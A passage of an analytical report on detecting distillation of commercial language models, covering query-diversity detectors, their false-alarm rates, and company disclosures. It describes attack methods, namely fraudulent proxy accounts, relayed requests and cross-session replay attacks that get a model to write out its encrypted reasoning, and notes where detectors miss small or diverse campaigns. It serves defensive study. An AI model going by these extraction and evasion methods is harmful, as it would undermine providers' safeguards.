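| Film reviews (SST-2) | 88.0% | 52.7% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| Reading-comprehension questions (SQuAD) | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 90.7% | 4.0% |

*MMD detection when 5% of the window is attack queries*

On average, MMD caught 82.5% of the windows with random words and 18.0% of those with Wikipedia text. Detection was lowest for SQuAD and BoolQ, which pair each question with a Wikipedia passage. People who distill modern language models send meaningful text, so the results for random words are a poor guide to how well MMD would detect them. A difference in source can't explain all the detections, however, because MMD still caught all the pure attack windows for SQuAD and BoolQ, and 51% to 61% of the windows with 10% Wikipedia queries.

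Two pairs involve attacks designed for large language models. In the Model Leeching pair, both sides use SQuAD questions, and the detector caught every attack window even at 5%. It may be detecting only the attack's template, and an honest company that wraps customers' questions in its own template would differ from plain questions in much the same way. The medical pair is a better test because both sides ask about medicine. MMD caught 46.7% of those attack windows at 5%, with a standard deviation of 37 points over the three seeds, and all of them at 10%. Even in this pair, the attack queries came from a program and the legitimate ones from people using a chatbot.

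The experiments don't include an honest customer whose queries differ from those in the reference pool. MMD gives the same value when the two windows are swapped, so someone sending film reviews to a provider whose past traffic was mostly Wikipedia text would get about the same high score as in the reverse case. A new customer with an unusual but legitimate task could therefore look like an attacker.

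The legitimate windows were also easier to recognize as legitimate than real sessions would be. Liu and colleagues drew them at random from the same dataset as the reference pool, so each window had nearly the same mix of subjects as the pool. One person's 1,500 queries usually cover far fewer subjects than 1,500 queries drawn from everyone. The results for individual pairs imply that the detector flagged about six of the 2,100 legitimate windows, but these windows were not all independent tests. Fifty windows of 1,500 queries need 75,000 different queries. Because 80% of each dataset went into the reference pool, the full dataset would need 375,000. Most of the public datasets are much smaller, so their windows must have shared queries.

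The 0.3% figure therefore applies to large random mixtures from a fixed population. It is weak evidence about a single customer's session or about all customers' traffic in a different month.

The MMD result also doesn't measure how well semantic diversity works as a signal. The score can rise when the queries in a window are unusually similar to each other, because their average similarity is one term in the formula. It can also rise when their subject is unusual, and a provider can't tell from the score alone which of these caused an alarm.

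### The same test on real weeks of chat

Khilar tested the MMD detector on WildChat traffic in its original weekly order. He treated each anonymised network address as an account and simulated each campaign by replacing 50 accounts with attack accounts. Together the attack accounts sent about 1,640 queries a week, with each sending only as many as a typical user. They made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in a window. He set the threshold from the eight preceding weeks, aiming for false alarms in 1% of weeks, and counted a detection only if the detector did not also flag the same week without the campaign.

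| Queries sent by the 50 accounts | MMD | Khilar's two-scale test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Generated mathematics problems | 60% | 93% |
| Generated programming problems | 32% | 62% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects | 1% | 1% |
| Real chat prompts on a narrow subject | 27% | 12% |
| Random real chat prompts | 1% | 1% |
| No campaign (false alarms) | 11.6% | 0.7% |

MMD raised almost 12 times as many false alarms as intended, although Khilar recalibrated it regularly, as Liu and colleagues recommend. He attributes such failures to weekly changes in the subjects people ask about and to groups of ordinary users who behave alike, such as students with the same homework deadline. Drawing queries at random from a pool removes these patterns, so a threshold set on shuffled queries can look reliable in development and fail in use. MMD caught only 58% of the mathematics campaigns even with a threshold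 adjusted afterwards to give exactly 1% false alarms, which no provider could do in practice.

His two-scale test looks for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way:

1. It summarises the subjects of each account's queries and compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic.
2. It selects a group $G$ of accounts that differ from normal in the same direction.
3. It measures how concentrated the group's queries are on broad subjects, $S_{\text{broad}}$, and at the level of near-duplicates, $S_{\text{fine}}$. Both equal 1 for independent queries. The score is
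$$T(G) = \log S_{\text{broad}}(G) - \log S_{\text{fine}}(G).$$
4. It flags the week if the score is higher than in almost all of the past weeks used for calibration.

If a group is 20 times as concentrated as normal on a broad subject and 4 times as concentrated at the level of near-duplicates, the score is $\log 5$, or about 1.6. A group that sends copies of one prompt gets a lower score because its near-duplicate concentration is also high. Changes in overall traffic tend to affect both concentrations, which helps keep the false alarm rate steady.

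Khilar designed this score to recognise generated training questions, which cover one subject without repeating themselves, but his experiments led him to conclude that it detects several accounts moving to the same unusual subject, whatever their purpose. The test caught campaigns of human-written school mathematics questions in 94% of weeks, against 79% for generated questions in the same comparison. It also flagged 79% to 80% of weeks in which honest users ran a standard mathematics benchmark from 3 or 10 accounts. His conclusion would also explain why neither detector caught the campaign most like general-purpose distillation, whose instructions covered many subjects.

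One very unusual account, such as an honest user who asks only about chemistry, can distort the original method's choice of group because it carries a lot of weight. Khilar's improved version, hollowed selection, removes each account's similarity to itself and gives every account equal weight, so only the direction of the difference counts. He then fixed all the settings and ran both versions once on 17 later weeks. The original caught 86% of the mathematics campaigns with a false alarm rate of 1.8%, and hollowed selection caught all of them with a rate of 1.9%. These results are stronger evidence than the earlier ones, because he had repeatedly adjusted his methods to the earlier weeks.

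However, a real campaign might be much harder to find than the simulated ones, because it could make up a much smaller share of accounts. Fifty accounts among 100,000, for example, would be 0.05%. When Khilar enlarged the population until the campaign was 0.5% of accounts, the original test's detection rate fell from 100% to zero, even with thresholds set afterwards. The campaign's accounts still exceeded the threshold when scored together, but the test no longer selected them. He found no detector that worked reliably when campaigns made up 2.5% of accounts or less. His data also come from a consumer chatbot rather than companies' programs.

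*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) uses the timing of requests. When software rotates through a list of access keys, neighbouring keys tend to be busy at the same time, and the number of busy keys stays unusually steady. Honest users also ask for key rotation to avoid rate limits, so this pattern is more useful for linking accounts than for identifying their purpose. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for bursts of queries, successive queries that differ by only one or two tokens, and answers to one user that vary unusually little. Jiang left query detection out of his comparison of defences and named it as future work.

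### Combining the three measures

A provider could combine semantic diversity $d$, output entropy $h$ and reconstruction likelihood $r$ in one score. Logistic regression is a simple way to do it:

$$\Pr(\text{distillation} \mid d, h, r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d + b_2 h + b_3 r)}}.$$

The provider chooses the weights $b_0, \dots, b_3$ that best fit sessions whose purpose it already knows. If $b_1 = 0.7$, each one-unit increase in $d$ roughly doubles the odds of distillation, since $e^{0.7} \approx 2$. Both high and low values of diversity and entropy can be suspicious, but a linear term alone would lower the estimated odds at one extreme. The provider should therefore add squared terms or replace each measure with its distance from the normal value.

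A likelihood ratio compares how common a combination of values is among distillers and among honest customers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(d, h, r \mid \text{distillation})}{p(d, h, r \mid \text{legitimate})}.$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging the sessions with the highest $\Lambda$ gives the highest possible true positive rate for a given false positive rate. But this assumes the provider knows both distributions. If the three measures were independent within each group, the provider could estimate a ratio for each and multiply them. Ratios of 4, 2 and 5 would make the session 40 times as probable under distillation as without it.

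The measures are unlikely to be independent. An honest mathematician who works on hard problems may have narrow queries, unusual output entropy and answers that would make good training data, all because of the subject. Multiplying the ratios would count the effect of the subject three times.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of $k$ measures follows a bell curve in both groups, with distillers' average $\delta$ standard deviations above honest customers', and every pair of measures has correlation $c$ within each group. The best combination separates the groups by

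$$\delta\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)c}}$$

standard deviations. With $\delta = 1$ and a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rates are:

| Measures used | True positive rate |
|---|---:|
| One | 9% |
| Three, uncorrelated | 28% |
| Three, with correlation 0.6 | 12% |

If the provider set its threshold as though the correlated measures were independent, its false positive rate would be about 6% instead of 1%.

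Correlation between signals can also help. Distillers may choose the same temperature on average as other customers, but temperature explains part of the variation in output entropy. In the same model, adding a signal like this to a single measure, with a correlation of 0.6 between them, raises the true positive rate from 9% to 14%. A provider could therefore gain more by recording the conditions that affect one measure than by adding two more measures that respond to the same subject.

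The harder problem is finding sessions to fit the weights to. *FDINet* (2023), a detector from the older literature on neural networks, trains a classifier on a list of scores for each query and averages its confidence over a batch. A provider could do the same with the three measures, but if the training examples come from public datasets, the classifier may learn to recognise the datasets. Khilar tried a classifier that distinguishes dataset questions from ordinary chat. It ranked the groups his test selected with some success, but it caught no campaigns at a 1% false alarm rate because, in every week, the accounts that most resembled datasets were honest.

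Simulated sessions have a similar weakness. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) describes a simulator in which active distillers send about 33 requests a session and honest heavy users about 25, so their request counts overlap. The simulator sends 95% of distillers' sessions through the programming interface (API), against 25% of heavy users' sessions. A classifier trained on these sessions would learn that API use multiplies the odds of distillation by 3.8, but that number comes from the simulator's settings. API use also would not help distinguish one API customer from another.

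If the provider has no known distillation sessions, it could apply Mahalanobis distance directly to the three measures. This accounts for correlations between them and flags extremes in either direction, but it only measures how unusual a session is, and many honest customers also have unusual sessions.

Searches of research preprints found no published test of a detector that combines semantic diversity, output entropy and reconstruction likelihood, on either language models or older classifiers. A useful test would compare the combined detector with its best single measure at the same false positive rate, using complete sessions from real customers and attacks that were not used to fit the detector's weights.

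The evidence is better for combining query measures with information from outside the queries. Khilar assumed that payment or network records had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts. Adding the 50 accounts whose query variation was most similar to that of the identified accounts recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. He set the thresholds afterwards and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, so a real provider would probably recover less.

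## What do AI companies use to detect distillation, and what have they reported?

Khilar assumed that the provider had already found part of a campaign through payment or network records before comparing queries. AI companies describe much the same approach to real campaigns. They look for accounts that share payment methods, network addresses or timing, and they use the queries to find more such accounts and to work out what the distiller wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI have published most of the available figures, which include counts of accounts and requests and some measurements of their defences, but no true positive rate for detecting distillation.

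### Anthropic's first disclosure

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

| Company | Exchanges | What the queries collected | What tied them to the company |
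|---|---:|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task, grades for other answers, rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure and the company's product roadmap |

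Request metadata is the information that accompanies a query, such as its time and network address. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic also found identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. It interpreted these as load balancing, or spreading requests over many accounts so that none reaches a usage limit or attracts attention. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used several types of account and several routes to the model.

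Anthropic also found clues in the queries themselves. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces worked solutions for a student model without access to Claude's actual reasoning. Anthropic names three hallmarks of a distillation attack: a huge volume of queries in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially useful for training. It says it has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to find these patterns, with separate tools for detecting coordinated accounts and prompts that ask for reasoning. It gave no error rates for any of them.

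Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many honest developers also switch models on release day, so the switch is weak evidence of distillation. It fits Anthropic's explanation because the company had already connected the accounts to MiniMax by other means.

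Outsiders cannot check the total of 16 million. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, carefully described it in testimony to the US Senate as the number of interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts". The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company learned. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the total, but its 150,000 exchanges were 150 times the number of examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used to train s1.

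### Relayed questions and replayed reasoning

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One of its distillation cases involved Anthropic's most capable class of models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Anthropic also says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, one request linked to the Chinese military was for an analysis of surveillance camera footage.

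Relaying a customer's question and passing back the answer is not itself distillation, but it would give Moonshot a large collection of realistic questions and good answers. Semantic diversity would be a poor way to detect the relaying, because the questions came from people using a chatbot and so probably covered about as many subjects as ordinary traffic. Each account sent about 55 requests on average, or just under 40 a week. That is close to the rate in Khilar's simulations, where both detectors missed nearly all the campaigns of random chat prompts.

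The same threat report describes an attack on Claude's withheld reasoning. Some providers give the customer's software an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning. The software can't read the copy but sends it back with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without the provider storing anything. Anthropic says Moonshot saved these encrypted copies, put them into new sessions and got Claude to write out the reasoning in plain text. Anthropic calls this a cross-session replay attack.

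On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a similar campaign against its own models. The first requests arrived in small numbers on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users and had fully disrupted the activity by 28 July. Some operators used replay attacks like the one on Claude, but OpenAI says they never broke the encryption.

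OpenAI said the 16,000 requests were attempts that had not necessarily succeeded. Tom's Hardware points out that the company didn't give a success rate, name the models or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group, though it attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) found no technical evidence for that attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to give the outlet more information, citing security.

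The evidence that the attack was possible is better. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated 10 August, describes independent researchers' tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers gave a capable model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. OpenAI confirmed that the attacks reported to it were real, and the researchers could no longer carry them out after the providers acknowledged the report. They ran their test in early July, just as the campaign was beginning. A detector that looks only for this kind of request can't distinguish a researcher checking for the flaw from a distiller exploiting it.

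The three disclosures imply very different amounts of traffic per account.

| Activity | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot's relayed requests over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 55 |
| OpenAI's extraction pattern on 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 4 |

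A few accounts may have been much busier than these averages, but four requests are too few for a useful measure of query diversity. A provider could recognise such a campaign only by finding something suspicious in a single request or by linking accounts first.

### Anthropic's October safeguards

By October 2026, Anthropic was concentrating on preventing distillers from extracting Claude's reasoning. In a post on 12 October, it reported that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before. The post described three kinds of safeguard.

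Anthropic first restricted how customers can move reasoning between conversations, models and accounts. For example, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain parts of the earlier conversation when using Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read the newer models' reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the resulting reasoning.

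A two-stage classifier then looks for requests that try to extract reasoning, directly or indirectly. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* had already described a similar design for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. It is acceptable for the first classifier to raise many false alarms because it doesn't block anyone. If it wrongly flagged 5% of honest requests and the second classifier wrongly confirmed 1% of those, the system would block only 0.05% of honest requests. But an attack gets through if either classifier misses it. If the first caught 95% of attacks and the second caught 90% of those, the system would catch 85.5%.

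According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic says its distillation classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1% and is "roughly as robust" as its safeguards against helping to build biological weapons. This rate is presumably per request, since the classifier blocks requests, so it could still wrongly block almost 1,000 of every million honest requests. Without a true positive rate, we cannot tell how much detection Anthropic gave up to keep false alarms that low.

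A low false positive rate is easier to achieve for this task than for distillation in general. A request to transcribe an encrypted block is unusual, and a provider that can read the hidden reasoning can check whether the output repeats it. A request for ordinary worked solutions isn't unusual and can't be checked this way. The 0.1% figure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic can recognise someone collecting only final answers, let alone with equally few false alarms.

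Persistent offenders face bans, limits on use and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after an operation began. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers, if it estimates that the filter's false positive rate is below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts expensive, but honest customers may also have to pay for requests blocked by mistake. Some developers had to change their software because of the new restrictions on reasoning. Anthropic also says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

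Anthropic measured the 90% to 99% reduction itself, and KultureGeek cautions that the figure doesn't come from an independent audit. Anthropic can only count the tokens extracted by distillers it has identified. Suppose the known distillers extracted 100 million tokens a week before the change and 1 million after it, while an undiscovered group extracted 20 million a week throughout. Anthropic would report a 99% reduction, but the true reduction would be from 120 million to 21 million, or about 83%. The distillers may also have moved to other providers. Anthropic concedes that it doesn't know how long the safeguards will withstand new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

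### OpenAI's November tests

OpenAI published its own account on 20 November 2026, three days after it introduced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* describes OpenAI's defences against both single requests and campaigns. For single requests, OpenAI trains the model to refuse to reveal its reasoning while still explaining its answers to people who ask for legitimate reasons. Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, including anything it passes to other software. For campaigns, investigators combine signals from requests and accounts, act against the whole network of accounts once they confirm a violation, and share their findings with other providers.

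OpenAI also made GPT-6.2's encrypted reasoning usable only with the conversation that produced it. If a customer rewrites an earlier message, the system discards all the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker protections can no longer read this reasoning.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI used six attacker models that adjusted their attacks according to how the system responded.

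| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

*Average success rate of attacks in OpenAI's internal test*

These are large improvements, and the test is more demanding than one with a fixed list of prompts because its attackers adapt. However, an average of 0.2% could mean that every attack works once in 500 attempts, or that one attack in 500 works every time. The second would be much worse for OpenAI, because a distiller who found the working attack could reuse it until OpenAI noticed. The test also doesn't measure how many real campaigns OpenAI detects. A distiller who fails to extract any reasoning can still train a student on GPT-6.2's ordinary answers.

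OpenAI says it has acted each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in distillation, and that the pace rose considerably over the summer. A single network can include 20,000 accounts, so these figures don't show how many distillers there are. The rise may not mean that distillation increased, because OpenAI could have become better at finding distillers, or the same distillers could have opened new accounts faster after each round of bans.

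### Does hiding the reasoning prevent distillation?

OpenAI also tested how much more a student learns from a teacher's full reasoning than from what customers normally see, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's use of tools. It trained students from the same pretrained model on the teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version of the training data contained the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other contained only what customers see.

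After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the student trained on summaries. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. According to OKDIARIO, the student trained on the exact reasoning then stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing to answer the test questions. With less computing, the student trained on summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* gives a more favourable account, reporting that the advantage persisted at higher levels of computing. OpenAI concluded that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of offensive cyber skills.

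Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are much more doubtful. They object that researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, which assumes that the distiller stops training there. In their experiments, some defences that looked effective at that point failed after the student received reinforcement learning. Simple attacks using data easily available from current commercial models improved students' reasoning as much as more sophisticated ones that extracted the full hidden reasoning. They conclude that a defence probably won't work if the model's outputs contain enough information to reconstruct its reasoning approximately.

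OpenAI's results partly support this criticism, since reinforcement learning removed the advantage of exact reasoning at all but the highest level of computing. The disagreement is over how much the remaining advantage matters. It could matter a great deal for the hardest cyberattacks, because attackers may be willing to spend heavily on computing. An ordinary commercial competitor who wants a cheap model may find the summaries just as useful, so a 99% reduction in extracted reasoning could leave its student model almost as good as before.

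The same experiments are relevant to reconstruction likelihood, because a provider that trained a stand-in student only with supervised fine-tuning could overestimate the value of a session with full reasoning or underestimate the value of one with summaries. Adding reinforcement learning would make the estimate more realistic but require much more compute. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that batch-level defences, which consider many queries together, could be more effective than defences that protect only the reasoning.

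### Company signals and the three measures

The companies' descriptions overlap with the three measures only in part.

| What the companies report | Closest measure | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive prompts and a narrow range of subjects | Low semantic diversity | The companies look for it across linked accounts and publish no score or threshold |
| Content that is especially useful for training | High reconstruction likelihood | Anthropic doesn't describe training a student to check |
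| Students trained on full and summarised reasoning | Reconstruction likelihood | OpenAI compared kinds of output, not customers' sessions |
| Requests for hidden reasoning | None | One request can be enough to raise suspicion |
| Shared payments, coordinated timing and request metadata | None | These link accounts or identify their owner |

Of the three signals, query diversity has the clearest counterpart in what companies report. Anthropic's hallmarks of distillation describe unusually narrow traffic, the opposite of what B4B assumes. But Anthropic also says that DeepSeek collected reasoning on diverse tasks, so a rule that flagged only low diversity might have missed part of that campaign. The disclosed campaigns may also be unrepresentative, because a search for repetitive prompts mostly finds distillers who use them.

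Searches of the companies' posts and press coverage found no mention of output entropy as a signal, or of reconstruction estimates for individual sessions. This is only weak evidence that the companies don't use them, because explaining a detector in detail would show distillers what to change to avoid it.

Output entropy might help detect replay attacks. When a model copies text already in its context, the next token is nearly always obvious, so the output should have unusually low entropy. But quoting a contract or correcting the spelling in a letter would produce low entropy for the same reason. A provider that can compare the output with the hidden reasoning has little need to measure entropy for this purpose.

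Neither company has published a figure for the campaigns it missed. A company could estimate this by hiring outsiders to distill its model through ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the detection team, and counting how many of these attempts the team catches.

### Denials and doubts

The US government has made similar accusations. In an April 2026 memo quoted by ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and attempts to expose proprietary information through jailbreaks. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

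Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. By the end of September, OpenAI had attributed the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. The denial and the accusation could both be true, because those people could have collected a model's reasoning in July without Moonshot using it to create Kimi K3. In October, Anthropic accused another Chinese company, Z.ai, of trying to distill Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. A search found no public replies from DeepSeek or MiniMax to Anthropic's February figures.

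Other critics accept that distillation happens but dispute how the companies describe it. LawAI objects to the word "theft" because distillers don't break into a developer's systems. Toner describes the companies' complaint more narrowly, as a breach of their terms of service. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that distillation is a standard industry technique and that using closed commercial models for it has always been a grey area. Its examples include Nvidia, which distilled its Nemotron models largely from Chinese open models, and Elon Musk's xAI, which turned out to have distilled OpenAI's models.

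If distillation is this common, the disclosed campaigns may also be unrepresentative because they relied on disguise. The Chinese companies needed proxies and fraudulent accounts because Anthropic doesn't serve customers in China, and investigators could find the shared payment methods and coordinated timing of those accounts. An American company that distilled Claude through its own corporate account would need no disguise, so Anthropic would have to recognise the distillation from the queries and answers alone.

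## How many legitimate users would be flagged?

A provider that sees only queries and answers will flag some honest customers along with the distillers. If distillation is rare, most of the flagged customers may well be honest. Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are distillation, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.3%. The detector flags 900 of the distillation sessions and about 3,000 of the other 999,000. Its precision is about 23% (900 of 3,900), so more than three quarters of the flagged sessions are honest.

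If $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are distillation, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

| Distillation sessions per million | False positive rate | Distillation sessions flagged | Honest sessions flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 900 | 2,997 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
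| 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 90 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on the share of distillers caught. In the first row, raising the true positive rate to 100% would lift precision only from 23% to 25%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% doubles it. The row's 0.3% false positive rate comes from Liu and colleagues' MMD test on random mixtures of past queries, so the rate for real customers' sessions could well be higher. In the same test, Mahalanobis distance had a false positive rate of 14.2%, which would mean flagging about 142,000 of every million honest sessions. Its precision would be below 1% even if it caught every distiller.

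Security researchers call the mistake of ignoring $\pi$ the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson described it in 2000 for systems that detect network intruders. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, recalls that none of the data-mining detectors popular at the time proved viable, because their false alarm rates were too high. He thinks many people still don't understand how low that rate has to be.

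Providers don't know $\pi$ either. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out that the base rate of unknown attacks may itself need estimating. A provider could work backwards from the share of sessions flagged, $F$, using

$$\pi = \frac{F - f}{t - f}.$$

With 3,897 flags in a million sessions and a false positive rate of 0.3%, this gives 1,000 distillation sessions. But if the true false positive rate were 0.25%, the same number of flags would imply about 1,560, and at 0.35% only about 440. Company disclosures don't show what share of use is distillation either. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February but did not give the total number of accounts.

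The provider can improve precision by concentrating on groups in which distillation is more common. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support article on its restrictions on reusing reasoning, identifies new accounts as having the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. If 1% of new accounts' sessions were distillation, the detector with a 0.3% false positive rate would have a precision of 75% in that group. The honest customers it flagged would then all be new, with no past usage to help show that they are legitimate.

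### Requests, windows and accounts

The Straits Times quotes Anthropic's false positive rate as less than 0.1%, presumably of requests, while the 0.3% applies to windows of 1,500 queries. The smaller number doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrongly flagged customers. If false alarms were independent, an honest customer who sends $n$ requests would suffer at least one with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

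If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, a legitimate user has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm over 100 requests and a 63% chance over 1,000. If it instead wrongly flags 0.3% of windows of 1,500 queries, a company that sends 1.5 million queries a month fills 1,000 windows and has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm that month. Someone who asks 30 questions a week needs almost a year to fill one window.

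False alarms are unlikely to be independent, though. Software usually sends the same instructions with every request, so a classifier that misclassifies those instructions may flag one customer all day and no one else. Suppose a million customers send equal numbers of requests. A false alarm rate of 0.1% could mean that each customer loses one request in a thousand, or that 1,000 customers lose every request, which is far worse for those affected. Readers could tell these cases apart if providers published the share of honest accounts blocked in a month as well as the share of requests.

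Even a correct alarm can also flag honest users when a window mixes queries from several accounts. Suppose a distiller sent 5% of the 1,500 queries in a window, and each account sent 15 queries. The window would contain 100 accounts, five of which belong to the distiller. Restricting all 100 would harm 95 honest users, but it would not raise the false positive rate, because the window did contain distillation.

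### Honest customers who resemble distillers

Many ordinary uses of a language model would give unusual values on at least one of the three measures. The table below gives estimates based on how the measures work. We found no study that had computed all three for legitimate users.

| Legitimate use | Query diversity | Output entropy | Reconstruction likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a benchmark | Low for a single subject, high for a general test | High on the hardest questions | High if the answers include working |
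| Safety testing | Low, with many variants of one prompt | Low if the model keeps refusing | Low, since refusals teach little |
| Labelling data in bulk | Low, because of the fixed template | Low, since many labels are obvious | High for that one task |
| Making synthetic data with permission | High or low, as in distillation | High or low, as in distillation | High |
| Surveying a model's opinions | Low, with the same questions repeated | High if the answers vary | Low |
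| Running a coding agent | Low, since successive requests share most of their text | Low where the agent copies existing code | High after long use |
| Serving many customers through one account | High | Close to average | High after long use |

Benchmarking is probably the hardest of these to distinguish from distillation using queries. An evaluator may send the same questions a distiller would, ask for full working and save every answer. Khilar's detector flagged about 80% of the weeks in which honest users ran a mathematics benchmark.

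Requests for synthetic data made with permission can be identical to distillation traffic, and a provider can tell them apart only by checking the customer's contract. Even without such a contract, much distillation traffic may be fairly mundane. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls most distillation "rather benign" and describes it as using a model to process and refine data the developer already has. A retailer tidying its product descriptions might send much the same requests.

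Coding agents, which use a language model to write and run software, often send hundreds of requests for one task. Al-Sibai's *Anthropic Users Melt Down After Company Institutes New Rate Limits* reported in 2025 that some customers ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, "continuously in the background, 24/7". One of them used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 monthly plan. The top plan allowed up to 900 messages every five hours. At that rate, a subscriber could fill a 1,500-query window in a little over eight hours. The same subscriber could pass 670 exchanges, the average for the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic disclosed in February, in less than four hours.

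The work in these sessions also varies. Anthropic had a model read Claude Code transcripts and sort each interactive session by its main purpose. Operating software accounted for 17% of sessions, planning or exploring for 14%, and analysis or prose for 13%. A baseline for "coding customers" would therefore cover several kinds of traffic with different diversity and entropy. Searches found no published figure for the share of API traffic that comes from automated programs, or for how much a single customer's queries vary. Without such data, nobody outside the companies can estimate how many legitimate sessions fall into each row of the table.

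### What happens after a flag

How many errors a provider can tolerate depends on what it does to the people it flags. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged session is distillation, $B$ the benefit of acting against a distiller and $C$ the harm of doing the same to an honest customer. Acting is worthwhile when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

If a wrongful ban does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the provider should be at least 75% sure before banning anyone. If a discreet review does a fiftieth as much harm as a correct review does good, being 2% sure is enough to start one. A detector with a precision of 23% would justify the review but not the ban.

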